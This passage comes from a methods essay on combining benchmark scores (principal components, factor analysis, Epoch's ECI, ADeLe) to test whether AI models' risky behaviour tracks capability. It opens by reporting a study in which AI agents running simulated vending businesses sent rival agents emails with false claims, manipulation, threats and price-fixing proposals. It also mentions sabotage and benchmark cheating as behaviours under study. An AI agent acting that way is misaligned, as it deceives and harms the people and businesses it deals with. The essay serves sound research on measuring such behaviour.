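*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) avoids coupling by measuring capability outside the simulation in which it measures misalignment. The researchers analysed 2,583 emails between AI agents in Vending-Bench Arena (unrelated to the Arena leaderboard). Each agent runs a vending-machine business for a simulated year, competes with the others for the same customers and can email its rivals. The researchers counted an email as misaligned if it contained a false factual claim, manipulation, a threat or a proposal to collude on retail prices. About 12.6% of the emails met this definition.

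To measure capability, they ranked the models by profit in an earlier version of the simulation, in which each model runs a business without competitors. Profit in the competitive market would have been a poor measure, because tricking a rival into handing over stock would make an agent look more capable.

Across 12 models, the rank correlation between capability and the share of misaligned emails was −0.07. It stayed near zero when AI judges from two other companies classified the emails. Stronger models weren't noticeably more likely to target weaker ones either.

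With only 12 models, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.6 to +0.5, so this result doesn't rule out an effect of capability. Some of the individual rates are also very noisy. One model sent only 21 emails, so a single email changes its rate by almost 5 percentage points.

The outcome also combines behaviours that may have different causes. About 65% of the misaligned emails contained false claims, many of which may have been honest mistakes. The researchers looked at the reasoning summaries for 131 of them and found no explicit intention to deceive, though such summaries can omit things. The explicit intent they did find was mostly in proposals to collude. More capable models might make fewer mistakes about past payments but propose more price-fixing, and the two effects could cancel out in a single rate.

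## Combining many benchmarks into one score

Leaked questions or a burst of refusals can badly distort a model's result on one benchmark, but they have less effect on a score that combines dozens. Most combined scores come from one of two methods. Principal component analysis produces a weighted sum of benchmark scores. Item response theory, which Epoch AI uses for the ECI, estimates each model's capability together with each benchmark's difficulty.

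### Principal components

An invented panel of four models and three benchmarks is enough to show the whole calculation.

| Model | Maths | Coding | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 42% | 59% |
| B | 50% | 30% | 65% |
| C | 50% | 54% | 83% |
| D | 70% | 74% | 73% |

The analyst first standardises each benchmark by subtracting its average from each score and dividing by its standard deviation. Model C's knowledge score is 13 points above the average of 70%, and the standard deviation is 9 points, so its standardised score is 13/9, or 1.44. Without this step, the benchmark with the widest spread of scores would dominate the combined score.

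The first principal component is the weighted sum of benchmark scores that varies most from model to model, with the weights scaled so that their squares add up to 1. The weights depend only on the correlations, which here are 0.696 between maths and coding, 0.550 between maths and knowledge, and 0.533 between coding and knowledge. The calculation starts with a weight of 1 for every benchmark. The new weight for maths is the sum of all three current weights, each multiplied by that benchmark's correlation with maths, which is 1 for maths itself. This gives 1 + 0.696 + 0.550 = 2.25. The same calculation gives 2.23 for coding and 2.08 for knowledge. Rescaling the weights and repeating these steps until they stop changing gives 0.60 for maths, 0.59 for coding and 0.54 for knowledge. Knowledge has the lowest weight because it is the least correlated with the other two.

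The last step is to multiply each model's standardised scores by the weights and add them up. For model C, this gives 0.60 × 0 + 0.59 × 0.25 + 0.54 × 1.44 = 0.93.

| Model | Maths | Coding | Knowledge | First principal component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1.41 | −0.49 | −1.22 | −1.80 |
| B | 0.00 | −1.23 | −0.56 | −1.03 |
| C | 0.00 | 0.25 | 1.44 | 0.93 |
| D | 1.41 | 1.48 | 0.33 | 1.90 |

The last column gives the x-values for the regression. These scores are relative to the four models in this panel, because adding a fifth would change the averages, standard deviations and weights. Standardising also exaggerates small differences on saturated benchmarks. If every model scores between 96% and 98% on a test, the gaps may be mostly noise, but standardising makes them count as much as the gaps on any other test. It's better to drop such benchmarks before standardising.

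### The common factor model

Factor analysis starts from an equation for how the scores arise:

score = intercept + loading × factor + error

Each model has one value of the factor, and each benchmark has its own intercept and loading. The intercept is the expected score of a model whose factor value is zero, which the equation assumes is the same for every developer's models. The loading is the rise in expected score for each extra unit of the factor. The error covers everything else, including random noise and any ability that only that benchmark tests.

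With standardised scores, the correlation between two benchmarks should equal the product of their loadings, a rule Spearman used on his school marks. In the invented panel, the square of the maths loading is 0.696 × 0.550 / 0.533 = 0.72, so the loading is 0.85. The coding loading is 0.82 and the knowledge loading is 0.65.

A principal component summarises all the variation in the scores, including each benchmark's noise, while a factor accounts only for the variation the benchmarks share. The squared knowledge loading is 0.42, so the factor explains 42% of the variation in knowledge scores, and the other 58% counts as error. Because knowledge is a poor guide to the factor, the usual estimate of each model's factor value gives it only 37% of the weight it gives maths, compared with 91% in the principal component.

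The estimated factor values are −1.08, −0.59, 0.35 and 1.32. The models keep the same order as on the principal component, but the distances between them change. The gap between B and C is twice the gap between C and D on the principal component, but almost equal to it on the factor. Four models are far too few for a real factor analysis, and the two methods usually agree more closely when the battery (the set of benchmarks analysed together) is large.

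### From scores to capability and difficulty

Both methods above use straight lines, although benchmark scores can't go below 0% or above 100%. The ECI instead applies the S-shaped curve of item response theory to whole benchmarks:

expected score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. In logits, the expected score is slope × capability − slope × difficulty. This is the factor equation, with the slope as the loading and −slope × difficulty as the intercept.

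Suppose an easy benchmark has a difficulty of 130 and a hard one 150, and both have a slope of 0.10. A model with a capability of 145 then has a predicted score on the easy benchmark of σ(0.10 × (145 − 130)) = σ(1.5) ≈ 82%.

| Model's capability | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 135 | 62% | 18% |
| 145 | 82% | 38% |

A benchmark with a steeper slope separates models within a narrower range of capability. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. When capability rises from 140 to 150, the expected score on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, goes from 39% to 59%. On ARC-AGI, with a slope of 0.21, it goes from 25% to 72%.

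In practice, the analyst knows the scores and has to estimate the capabilities from them. The analyst can then compare models that never took the same test. Suppose an old model took only the easy benchmark and scored 62%, while a new one took only the hard benchmark and scored 50%. A third model took both and scored 82% on the easy one and 38% on the hard one. Its scores place it 15 points above the easy benchmark's difficulty and 5 points below the hard one's, so the hard benchmark is 20 points harder. The old model's score places it 5 points above the easy benchmark's difficulty. The new model's 50% places it exactly at the hard benchmark's difficulty, which is 20 points above the easy one's. The new model is therefore 15 points more capable than the old one, despite its lower score.

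That conclusion depends on the model that took both tests. If that model had scored 43% on the hard benchmark instead of 38%, the new model's lead would be about 2 points smaller. An index needs many models that link benchmarks by taking more than one, and it also uses them to estimate the slopes. GPT-5 mini is one such model in Epoch AI's data, with 78% on a mock mathematics competition and 19% on the much harder FrontierMath.

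### How the ECI is built

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) developed the method behind the ECI in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, using 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They left out any model with fewer than four scores. They fitted all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by minimising the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty on extreme values.

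The benchmark scores alone don't determine the scale, because adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, as does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, an old test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 at its high setting has 2.65.

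They also checked the scores against METR's time horizons, which they had not used in the fit. The capability scores predicted the logarithm of the time horizon with an R² of 0.85, accounting for 85% of the variation. The R² was 0.75 for GPQA Diamond scores in logits, and the median across the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. FrontierMath had a higher R², 0.97, but on only about ten models. This is decent evidence that combining benchmarks adds information, at least about the mostly software-related tasks that METR uses.

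The current index is larger, with 59 benchmarks and scores for 264 models released since 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. Epoch AI first rescales each benchmark's scores to correct for guessing and, where it knows how many questions are faulty, for the lower maximum score. It found errors in 43% of the questions in the main part of the original FrontierMath, so a raw score of 40% becomes about 70%. To be included in the index, a model needs at least four rescaled scores between 10% and 90%, because scores outside that range give little information about capability.

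Epoch AI now fits the index with Bayesian statistics, which give a range of plausible values for each model instead of a single best one. The published ECI is the average of that range, and its 90% interval leaves out the lowest and highest 5%. For example, OpenAI's o3 has an ECI of 147.1 (90% interval 145.3 to 148.5), and the March 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro has 144.6 (142.6 to 147.3). Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have no intervals because Epoch AI fixes them at 130 and 150, so every other model's interval is relative to those two.

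The interval is widest for models that find most of the benchmarks too easy or too hard. *A benchmark is a sensor* describes a benchmark score as a measurement whose error in capability units depends on where the model sits on the S-curve. For example, a benchmark might have a slope of 0.10 and noise of 5 percentage points at a score of 50%. At that score, one point of capability adds 2.5 percentage points, so the noise amounts to 2 capability points. At 95%, Epoch AI's formula reduces the noise to 2.2 percentage points, but one point of capability adds less than half a percentage point, so the noise amounts to about 4.6 capability points.

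Anthropic has run into this problem with its own version of the index, the Anthropic ECI. For the system card (a safety and capability report) for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic fitted the same kind of model to about 300 AI models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Most of the benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, which left its score uncertain. The later card for Claude Mythos 5.1 gives that model a score of 161.98, with a 95% interval from 158.20 to 169.00. The interval extends almost twice as far upwards as downwards, probably because few benchmarks are hard enough to rule out a higher capability.

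Those intervals come from refitting the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks, so they show how much the score depends on which benchmarks are included. Anthropic calls benchmark selection its greatest uncertainty.

Analysts shouldn't mix the two indexes. Few tests link Anthropic's internal results to the public ones, so Anthropic warns that its scores are not comparable with Epoch AI's. Anthropic has since scored Claude Fable 5.2 at 179.4 and an unreleased model at 186.3, according to *Seth Lifland's Shortform* (Lifland, 2026). Both organisations recalculate every score when new data arrive, so a panel that includes those models should take all its values from the same calculation.

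### Missing scores

No evaluator has run every model on every benchmark. Ho and colleagues had about a fifth of the possible scores. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, counts each reasoning-effort setting of a model as a separate entry and has only 6% of the possible scores, or about six per entry.

Ordinary principal component analysis needs a complete table, so analysts have to drop models, drop benchmarks or fill the gaps. Filling a gap with the benchmark's average can put models in the wrong order. If model D's coding score were missing from the invented panel and the analyst substituted the average of the other three, 42%, D's combined score would fall from 1.90 to 0.85, and model C's would rise from 0.93 to 1.81. D, the best model, would then appear well behind C, even though D beats C on two of the three tests.

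Item response models avoid this because they use only the scores that exist. They still assume that the missing scores would have followed the same curves, which may be false when developers choose what to publish. A developer that reports only the subjects its model is best at will make the model look more capable than it is. Epoch AI acknowledges this problem in its *FAQ* and reduces it by adding its own test results and those of independent leaderboards, which are published whether or not the model does well.

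Another remedy is to add assumptions about which models are better. The four-axis index nudges each release's score above its predecessor's in the same family, and the nudge is larger when the gap between releases is longer. This is sensible for tracking progress, but it would harm a regression of risky behaviour because it builds the release date into the capability measure. Epoch AI's index makes no assumption about release dates, developers or training compute, so it's the safer choice here.

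### Choosing the battery

The choice of benchmarks favours some developers over others. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than their overall capability predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Adding more coding tests would therefore raise Claude models' scores relative to Gemini models' and move Claude models to the right on the regression plot, without any change in the models. Scores also depend on how much developers train for the benchmarks. Epoch AI cites some evidence that developers of open-weight models optimise harder for benchmarks, which would make those models look more capable than they are.

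The ECI can also give near-duplicate benchmarks too much weight. It uses average scores on whole benchmarks, so splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight, as Ho and colleagues point out. Item response theory avoids this problem because it usually works with individual questions, but developers often don't publish results for individual questions. Epoch AI uses only the newer FrontierMath score when a model has scores on both versions.

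An analyst who wants to measure a narrower ability can use a subset of the benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* covers mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. For mathematics and software engineering, it keeps the difficulties and slopes from the main index and recalculates each model's capability from the relevant tests alone. If a model has a general score of 155 and a maths score of 160, it does as well on mathematics as a typical model with a general score of 160. The software engineering version would suit a study of sabotaged code better than the main index. However, Epoch AI scales these versions to rise at the same overall pace as the main index, so an analyst can't use them to tell whether coding has improved faster than other abilities.

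The battery must not contain the behaviour under study. Suppose an analyst averages 11 capability benchmarks and an honesty test, all standardised, and honesty has no correlation with the other 11. If those 11 correlate with one another at 0.675, the average correlation Ren and colleagues found, honesty will still correlate at 0.11 with the combined score because the score includes it. With only two capability benchmarks and the honesty test, the false correlation would be 0.48. For comparison, the correlation in the PropensityBench plot was about 0.10 in magnitude.

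Some published indexes have this problem. Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index gives a 5% weight to the share of cases in which a model doesn't hallucinate, so halving a hallucination rate of 40% would add one point to the index. Plotting hallucination against this index would therefore have the same flaw as plotting it against Arena's accuracy-weighted ratings.

The overlap in the ECI is less obvious. Its 59 benchmarks now include METR's time horizons, which cheating can lower, although a single benchmark should have only a small effect on the index. Including them also means that the ECI and the time horizon are no longer fully separate measures. Epoch AI publishes the code for the index, so an analyst studying cheating can refit it without METR's data or any other test on which cheating is common.

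### Matching the setting

A model can behave very differently at different reasoning-effort settings, but Epoch AI publishes one score for all of them, using the model's highest result on each benchmark across all settings. The ECI may therefore combine a mathematics result from one setting with a coding result from another, and so may not match the model's capability at any single setting.

Taking the highest result also favours models with more test runs, because the highest of several noisy results is likely to be inflated by luck, as with the best of several Arena ratings. If a model is tested in four equally good settings, with a noise of 3 percentage points in each result, the highest result will be about 3 points too high on average.

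The same model can score differently under different test conditions. Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI measured an average of 55% over 16 runs. Epoch AI attributes such gaps to differences in test setup. After adjusting for guessing, a gap of that size corresponds to about 5 capability points on a benchmark with a slope of 0.10.

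If the published score reflects high effort and the behaviour test used low effort, the model's plotted capability will be too high. Anthropic's index avoids this by scoring each configuration as a separate model. Outside researchers can do something similar by running the low-effort version on several ECI benchmarks, keeping Epoch AI's difficulties and slopes, and solving only for the missing capability. For instance, a version that scored 62% and 18% on the two invented benchmarks would get a capability of 135, regardless of the model's high-effort scores. If this is too expensive, they can at least run the behaviour test at the setting that produced most of the model's published scores.

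### Do equal steps mean anything?

According to Epoch AI's FAQ, the ECI scale is linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that the data can't establish this, because the size of each step comes from the S-curve that Epoch AI assumes. On the standard curve with a slope of 1, raising a benchmark score from 27% to 50% counts as one unit of capability, and raising it from 50% to 88% counts as two. Other S-shaped curves can fit benchmark scores about as well and would give different ratios. The ECI also assumes that every benchmark's curve has the same shape, apart from shifting and stretching. If each benchmark could have its own shape, the scores would determine only the order of the models.

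The argument is right about what the scores can prove, but it matters more for some uses than others. The essay reports a correlation of about 0.97 between ECI scores and their ranks, so replacing the scores with ranks changes the broad picture very little. A regression on a small panel of leading models is more fragile, because its slope may depend on a few gaps between scores.

Even the sign of a slope can depend on the scale used for capability, when the order of the models stays the same. Suppose three models, from least to most capable, have risky behaviour rates of 30%, 50% and 28%. If their capability scores are 1, 2 and 3, the regression slope is −1 percentage point per unit. If the scores are 0, 9 and 10, the slope is +0.8. The rank correlation is −0.5 in both cases. The sign can change only if the rate rises between some models and falls between others. If the rate falls with every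 step up in capability, the slope will be negative on any scale that preserves the order.

An analyst who trusts only the order of the scores can therefore report a rank correlation and say whether the rate rises or falls consistently. Claims that a behaviour levels off or speeds up at high capability also require meaningful spacing between scores, because stretching one end of the axis can create or remove a bend in the curve. A line fitted against the ECI could still forecast the rate in later models well even if equal steps on the index don't represent equal gains in capability. The analyst can check this by testing the line on models left out of the fit.

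A weakness of ranks is that they depend on which models are in the panel. If a company releases ten slightly different versions of a model, they take up ten ranks, and the models on either side of them appear much further apart. This affects regressions on ranks more than regressions on the ECI, because the ten versions would have similar ECI scores.

A slope per ECI point is easier to understand as a difference between two familiar models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, the scale's two anchors, are 20 points apart, so a slope of −0.5 percentage points per ECI point means the predicted rate is 10 percentage points lower for GPT-5 than for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

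### Separating size from capability

A combined score may largely reflect how big the models are. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that size predicts scores on the OpenLLM Leaderboard so strongly that both standard methods, factor analysis and principal component analysis, largely measure it. Factor analysis has no term for size, so its main factor becomes a stand-in for the number of parameters. Principal components have the same problem. They also absorb noise, so they fit the chosen benchmarks too closely and predict new ones less well.

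Kearns's structured capabilities model puts size and capability at separate stages. In simplified form:

capability = effect of size × log(parameters) + remainder

score = intercept + loading × capability + error

Model size can affect a score only through capability, and two models of the same size can still have different capabilities. The full version estimates several capabilities. It removed the dominant factor that had been a proxy for size, and it fitted the data better than ordinary factor analysis after adjusting for each method's complexity. It also predicted scores on tests not used to fit it more accurately than the method based on principal components.

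Whether size should count as part of capability depends on the purpose of the regression. A forecaster can include size, because larger models are more capable. Someone trying to explain risky behaviour has more reason to separate size from capability, since size may correlate with spending on safety training. The remainder in Kearns's first equation would show whether models that are unusually capable for their size behave differently. But the calculation needs parameter counts, so for now it works mainly on open-weight models.

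## Whether one number is enough

A combined score puts each model at a single point on the horizontal axis, which works well if models differ mainly in overall capability. But two models with the same combined score may differ a lot in the coding skill needed for sabotage or the social understanding needed for manipulation. Several research groups have counted the dimensions on which models differ, and their answers range from one to eight.

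### Counts from one to eight

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, found three factors in scores from HELM, a broad collection of language tests. They interpreted the factors as reasoning, comprehension and language modelling (predicting the next word of a text). The factors were only moderately correlated, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.51. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow instructions, was correlated with better reasoning (+0.44) but worse language modelling (−0.50). Averaging the two abilities would largely hide both relationships.

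Studies of larger panels of models have usually found one dominant factor. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) found one among 591 models, and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) found one among 156. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) found that one principal component captured most of the variation among base models, which have had no training after pretraining. It interpreted the next two components as reasoning and programming. By contrast, *From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) kept eight factors and named them after skills such as long-document comprehension and social and ethical judgement.

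| Study | Models | Tests | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | factor analysis | three factors, 82% of the variation |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | factor analysis | general factor, 66%, plus a smaller one for knowledge and reading |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | principal components | first component nearly 80%, first three about 97% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | factor analysis | one factor, 75% |
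| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | factor analysis | eight factors |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | principal components | first component 90% |
| Hardy and colleagues | over 4,000 | 6 | comparison of six structures | general factor plus one for each benchmark |

Hardy and colleagues used models' answers to individual questions from the Open LLM Leaderboard. The structures they compared included a single general factor, an unrelated ability for each benchmark, and abilities that correlate with one another. They preferred a bifactor structure, in which each answer depends on a general factor and on a factor specific to the benchmark:

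P(correct) = σ(a × general factor + c × benchmark factor − difficulty)

This structure predicted answers left out of the fit with an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.90 for the general factor alone. A single number therefore predicted most answers well. A structure with unrelated abilities also reached 0.95, but it can't explain why the benchmarks correlate. Some pairs of questions were more closely related than even the preferred structure predicted.

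The general factor also had a steadier relationship with model size. Hardy and colleagues measured this steadiness as

reliability = slope² / (slope² + variance of the slope)

The reliability was 0.53 for raw scores and 0.97 for the general factor. If a tenfold increase in size added 10 points on average, a reliability of 0.53 would mean that the gain typically varied by about 9 points either way, while 0.97 would mean less than 2. The researchers warn that the two figures aren't directly comparable. The first includes differences between benchmarks, contributors and types of model, while the second comes from an analysis that already controls for much of that noise. The general factor is probably a steadier measure than a raw average, but the gap between the figures exaggerates the improvement.

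The choice between the general factor and the leaderboard's original ranking matters most for the strongest models. When the researchers ranked the models by the general factor, the new ranking correlated at 0.86 with the original, but only one model from the original top 1% stayed in the top 1%.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes a second dimension of benchmark performance that varies by company. The first principal component of the data behind the ECI captured about half the variation and gave every benchmark a positive weight. Models scored high on the second component if they were good at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, but weak at vision and very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models on this component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. These results are from 2025, and newer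 models from the two companies may differ in other ways.

The four-axis version of the ECI needs extra dimensions partly because it includes people. Most people find the puzzles in ARC-AGI easy and do little better than guessing on GPQA, while many models do the reverse, so no single scale can rank both groups correctly. The index has separate axes for abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, agentic tasks and older question-answering tests, and it predicts scores left out of the fit much better than a one-dimensional version. However, repeated fits to the data gave two different sets of axes until the index's creators added assumptions about how groups of people rank and how successive releases improve. The axis for older tests may also reflect release dates more than ability, because the eight tests that define it most clearly were last run on models from mid-2024 or earlier.

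### How many factors to keep

One principal component can explain most of the variation in scores even when the tests clearly measure two abilities. Suppose a battery has three coding tests and three science tests, and scores correlate at 0.9 within each subject and 0.6 between subjects. Each component has an eigenvalue, which measures the variation it captures in units of one standardised test. The first component has an eigenvalue of 1 + 2 × 0.9 + 3 × 0.6 = 4.6, or 77% of the variation across the six tests. This is close to the share that Haznitrama and colleagues found for their single factor. The second component contrasts coding with science and has an eigenvalue of 1 + 2 × 0.9 − 3 × 0.6 = 1.0, or 17% of the variation.

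Analysts need a rule for deciding how many components to keep. Kaiser's rule keeps every component with an eigenvalue above 1, but it keeps too many when there are many tests and few models. In random data for 60 models and 44 tests, the largest eigenvalue would be a little over 3, and more than a dozen would exceed 1. Maimon and colleagues applied Kaiser's rule, along with a threshold of 85% of the variation, to a table of that size. They kept eight components, but they don't claim that eight is the only correct number.

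Parallel analysis takes the size of the table into account:

1. Calculate the eigenvalues of the real scores.
2. Shuffle each benchmark's scores among the models, which removes any real correlation between benchmarks.
3. Calculate the eigenvalues of the shuffled table.
4. Repeat the shuffling many times.
5. Keep the first real component if its eigenvalue is larger than the first eigenvalue in, say, 95% of the shuffled tables. Then compare the second with the second, and so on, stopping at the first failure.

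Some analysts generate random numbers instead of shuffling. Haznitrama and colleagues found one factor using parallel analysis, which also supports one component in Krakauer's data. Epoch AI's second component was borderline.

Parallel analysis can miss a real second dimension when the first is very strong. The eigenvalues always add up to the number of tests, so a large first one leaves little for the rest. In the coding and science example, the second eigenvalue is 1.0. Random data for six tests and 100 models would give a second eigenvalue slightly above 1, so parallel analysis would keep only one component.

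Ilić and Gignac may have had this problem. Parallel analysis suggested one dimension, but a one-factor model didn't reproduce the correlations well. Its Tucker-Lewis index, a measure of fit, was 0.81, and they required at least 0.95. The model they accepted has a general factor and a smaller factor for knowledge and reading, and it allows three pairs of similar tests to correlate beyond what the factors explain. The three-factor model from Burnell and colleagues fitted even worse, at 0.61 on the same index, although their panel was very small.

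Another way to look for a second dimension is to remove the first component and see which benchmarks still correlate. Krakauer did this with five benchmarks and found that 7 of the 10 remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24 across all 10. Removing a component that weights five benchmarks about equally forces the average close to −0.25, even if only noise remains, so the negative correlations aren't evidence of competing abilities. The positive correlations are more informative. Competition mathematics still correlated with GPQA at +0.59, and school-level mathematics with writing short programs at +0.53. This suggests that hard reasoning and routine execution are partly separate, though the analysis had only 19 models.

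### Why the panel and battery change the count

Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks in its database. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as coding, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. Epoch AI warns that wide ranges of release dates raise these figures, since newer models tend to be better at everything.

Progress between generations of models can make two skills correlate strongly even when they are unrelated within each generation. For example, three generations might have average scores of 40, 60 and 80 on both coding and science. If each skill has a standard deviation of 10 points within each generation and the two are uncorrelated there, they still correlate at 0.73 across all three generations.

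To test how much of the general factor comes from release dates, Krakauer removed each benchmark's trend over time. The first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%, and all ten correlations between benchmarks stayed positive, so release dates explain only part of the general factor.

Krakauer also found that the first component's share on four benchmarks fell from 92% among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% among four models released from September 2024 onwards. He interprets this as a sign that models are becoming more specialised. They may be, but four models are too few to establish it, because even four unrelated benchmarks would typically give a first component of around 60% by chance with so few models. When he analysed models from all periods together, the share was 93%.

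The choice of tests matters as much as the choice of models. Ilić and Gignac took nine of their 12 tests from MMLU, and their three knowledge scores correlated with one another at 0.98 or more. Ilić and Gignac acknowledge that a narrow battery may have strengthened their general factor. Burnell and colleagues found a language-modelling factor partly because their battery included four tests of predicting text, a kind of test the other batteries mostly lacked.

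In *ADeLe: Why It Matters and Why the AI Community Should Adopt It*, the ADeLe Team points out that factor analysis can't detect an ability that all the models have or all of them lack, because it produces no differences between them. If almost no model in a panel can carry out a long cyberattack, hacking skill won't appear as a factor. It may appear a year later, when some models can.

The jagged performance of language models, which can solve very hard problems and fail easy ones, is compatible with a count of one to three abilities, although the team also argues that it is not. If every model is good at trivia and bad at spatial puzzles, all of them are jagged in the same way, and the differences between them can still lie along one dimension.

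Another problem is that many of the models are near-copies of each other. OpenAI and Cohere supplied 17 of the 29 models that Burnell and colleagues analysed, and many of these were different sizes or updates of the same model. Hardy and colleagues point out that many entries on the Open LLM Leaderboard are modified versions of a few base models. Treating near-copies as independent makes the results look more precise than they are and biases the factors towards the most copied families. Ilić and Gignac reduced 3,862 entries to 591, partly by removing models with similar names, and got much the same results from less strictly filtered samples. But filtering by name can miss models that share a base model.

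### What the general factor might be

Spearman attributed the regular ratios between his correlations, a pattern he called a hierarchy, to a common cause. In *A Hierarchy without a General Factor* (1916), Thomson used dice throws to represent abilities and showed that the same pattern can arise without a common cause. In a simplified version of his theory, there are 100 small, unrelated abilities, and a test score is the sum of the abilities the test uses. Test A uses a random 64 of them, test B uses 49 and test C uses 36. A and B share about 31 abilities. Their correlation is the number they share divided by the square root of 64 × 49, which is 0.56. The same calculation gives 0.48 for A and C and 0.42 for B and C.

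A common cause would produce exactly these correlations if the three tests depended on it with weights of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. Factor analysis uses only the correlations, so it can't distinguish between the two theories. In a language model, the small abilities might be facts and methods learned from text, many of which are useful on several benchmarks.

Krakauer also cites mutualism, a theory that Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed in 2006. According to this theory, abilities begin unrelated but help one another to develop. In a simple version with two abilities, each reaches a level equal to

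own limit + m × level of the other ability

If the two limits are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the final levels will correlate at 2m/(1 + m²), which is 0.8 when m is 0.5. Something similar could happen during a language model's training if better reading helps it learn mathematics from textbooks and better mathematics helps it understand technical writing.

Epoch AI describes two possible explanations specific to AI. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on very different tasks, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, but developers improve all the abilities at once because customers want models that can do many things. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. The contingent world also has a common cause of a sort, the developer's budget, but it lies outside the model.

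The Claude component is slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and its models didn't become equally strong at advanced mathematics. Epoch AI suggests a better test, which is to see whether scores on an unusual benchmark follow general capability. Haznitrama and colleagues ran something close to this, using three tests adapted from neuropsychology. Across ten models, the average score on these tests correlated at 0.86 with the average of 11 ordinary benchmarks. But one of the tests, a set of visual pattern puzzles, correlated with them at only 0.09. General capability seems to extend to some unfamiliar tasks and not to others, though ten models are too few to tell which.

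Model size is another candidate for the common cause. Kearns found that the dominant factor in one large panel was mostly a proxy for size. In Ilić and Gignac's panel, however, the rank correlation between size and the general factor was only 0.62. Size accounts for less than 40% of the variation in ranks there, so other differences between the models must matter too.

### When a summary is enough

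A summary of benchmark scores is enough for forecasting, as long as it keeps predicting new results. Ruan and colleagues predicted GPT-4's performance on agentic tasks from the benchmark scores of weaker models without knowing why those scores were correlated. But if the correlations depend on which abilities developers choose to invest in, a forecast could fail as soon as developers start to invest in different ones.

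A single summary score is also enough to check whether a safety benchmark adds information beyond capability tests. It is enough for comparing developers too, provided that it covers the abilities that affect the behaviour.

Claims about what would happen if a developer made a model more capable are different because they are causal. Suppose honesty rises with the general factor. If one underlying ability produces both, improving it should make models more honest. If the general factor only summarises many small abilities, the effect on honesty will depend on which ones the developer improves. Better knowledge might reduce false statements, while better planning might make deception easier.

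### Rating the demands of tasks

An analyst can avoid extracting factors from a panel by deciding in advance which abilities to measure. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) developed one such method, ADeLe (annotated demand levels), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. ADeLe rates the demands of each question on 18 scales, from 0 (no demand) to 5 and above. Eleven scales cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover areas of knowledge, and the other two rate how unusual the question is and how much work it involves.

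For example, a model might have to predict where a character in a story will look for a marble that someone moved while she was away. This question may rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. Zhou and colleagues wrote a detailed rubric for each scale and had a language model apply the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks. They then gave the questions to 15 models and plotted each model's success rate against the level of demand on each scale. Each curve gives an estimate of the model's ability on that scale, and the 18 estimates form a profile.

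The profile can help explain a failure. Suppose a model has levels of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four abilities, and a task demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail because its second ability is too low, even though its average ability is higher than the average demand.

Profiles also show how training affects different abilities. Knowledge depended mostly on model size, while models trained to reason step by step were better at logic, mathematics and, more surprisingly, understanding people. When the researchers used demand levels to predict success on questions from unfamiliar tasks, the AUROC for individual models ranged from 0.73 to 0.85.

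A profile doesn't change when an analyst adds other models to the panel, which is a clear advantage over principal components and the ECI. But experts have to choose the scales, and the language model that applies the rubrics can make mistakes. The original 15 models are also old, with OpenAI's o1 among the strongest, so an analyst would have to run the questions on newer models.

Eighteen abilities are also far too many for a regression on a panel of 20 models. It would be better to rate how much the tasks in the risk test require each ability. If a sabotage test mainly requires logical reasoning and knowledge of software, the analyst can use those two abilities as predictors. Ideally, the analyst would choose them before seeing how often each model misbehaves, because with 18 abilities to try, some will correlate with the misbehaviour rates by chance.

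### When a small second dimension carries the risk

A dimension that explains little of the variation in benchmark scores can still explain all the variation in risky behaviour. In this invented panel, developer X's models are slightly better at agentic tasks and developer Y's are slightly better at mathematics.

| Model | Developer | Agentic score | Maths score | Average | Risky behaviour rate |
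|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | X | 42 | 38 | 40 | 20% |
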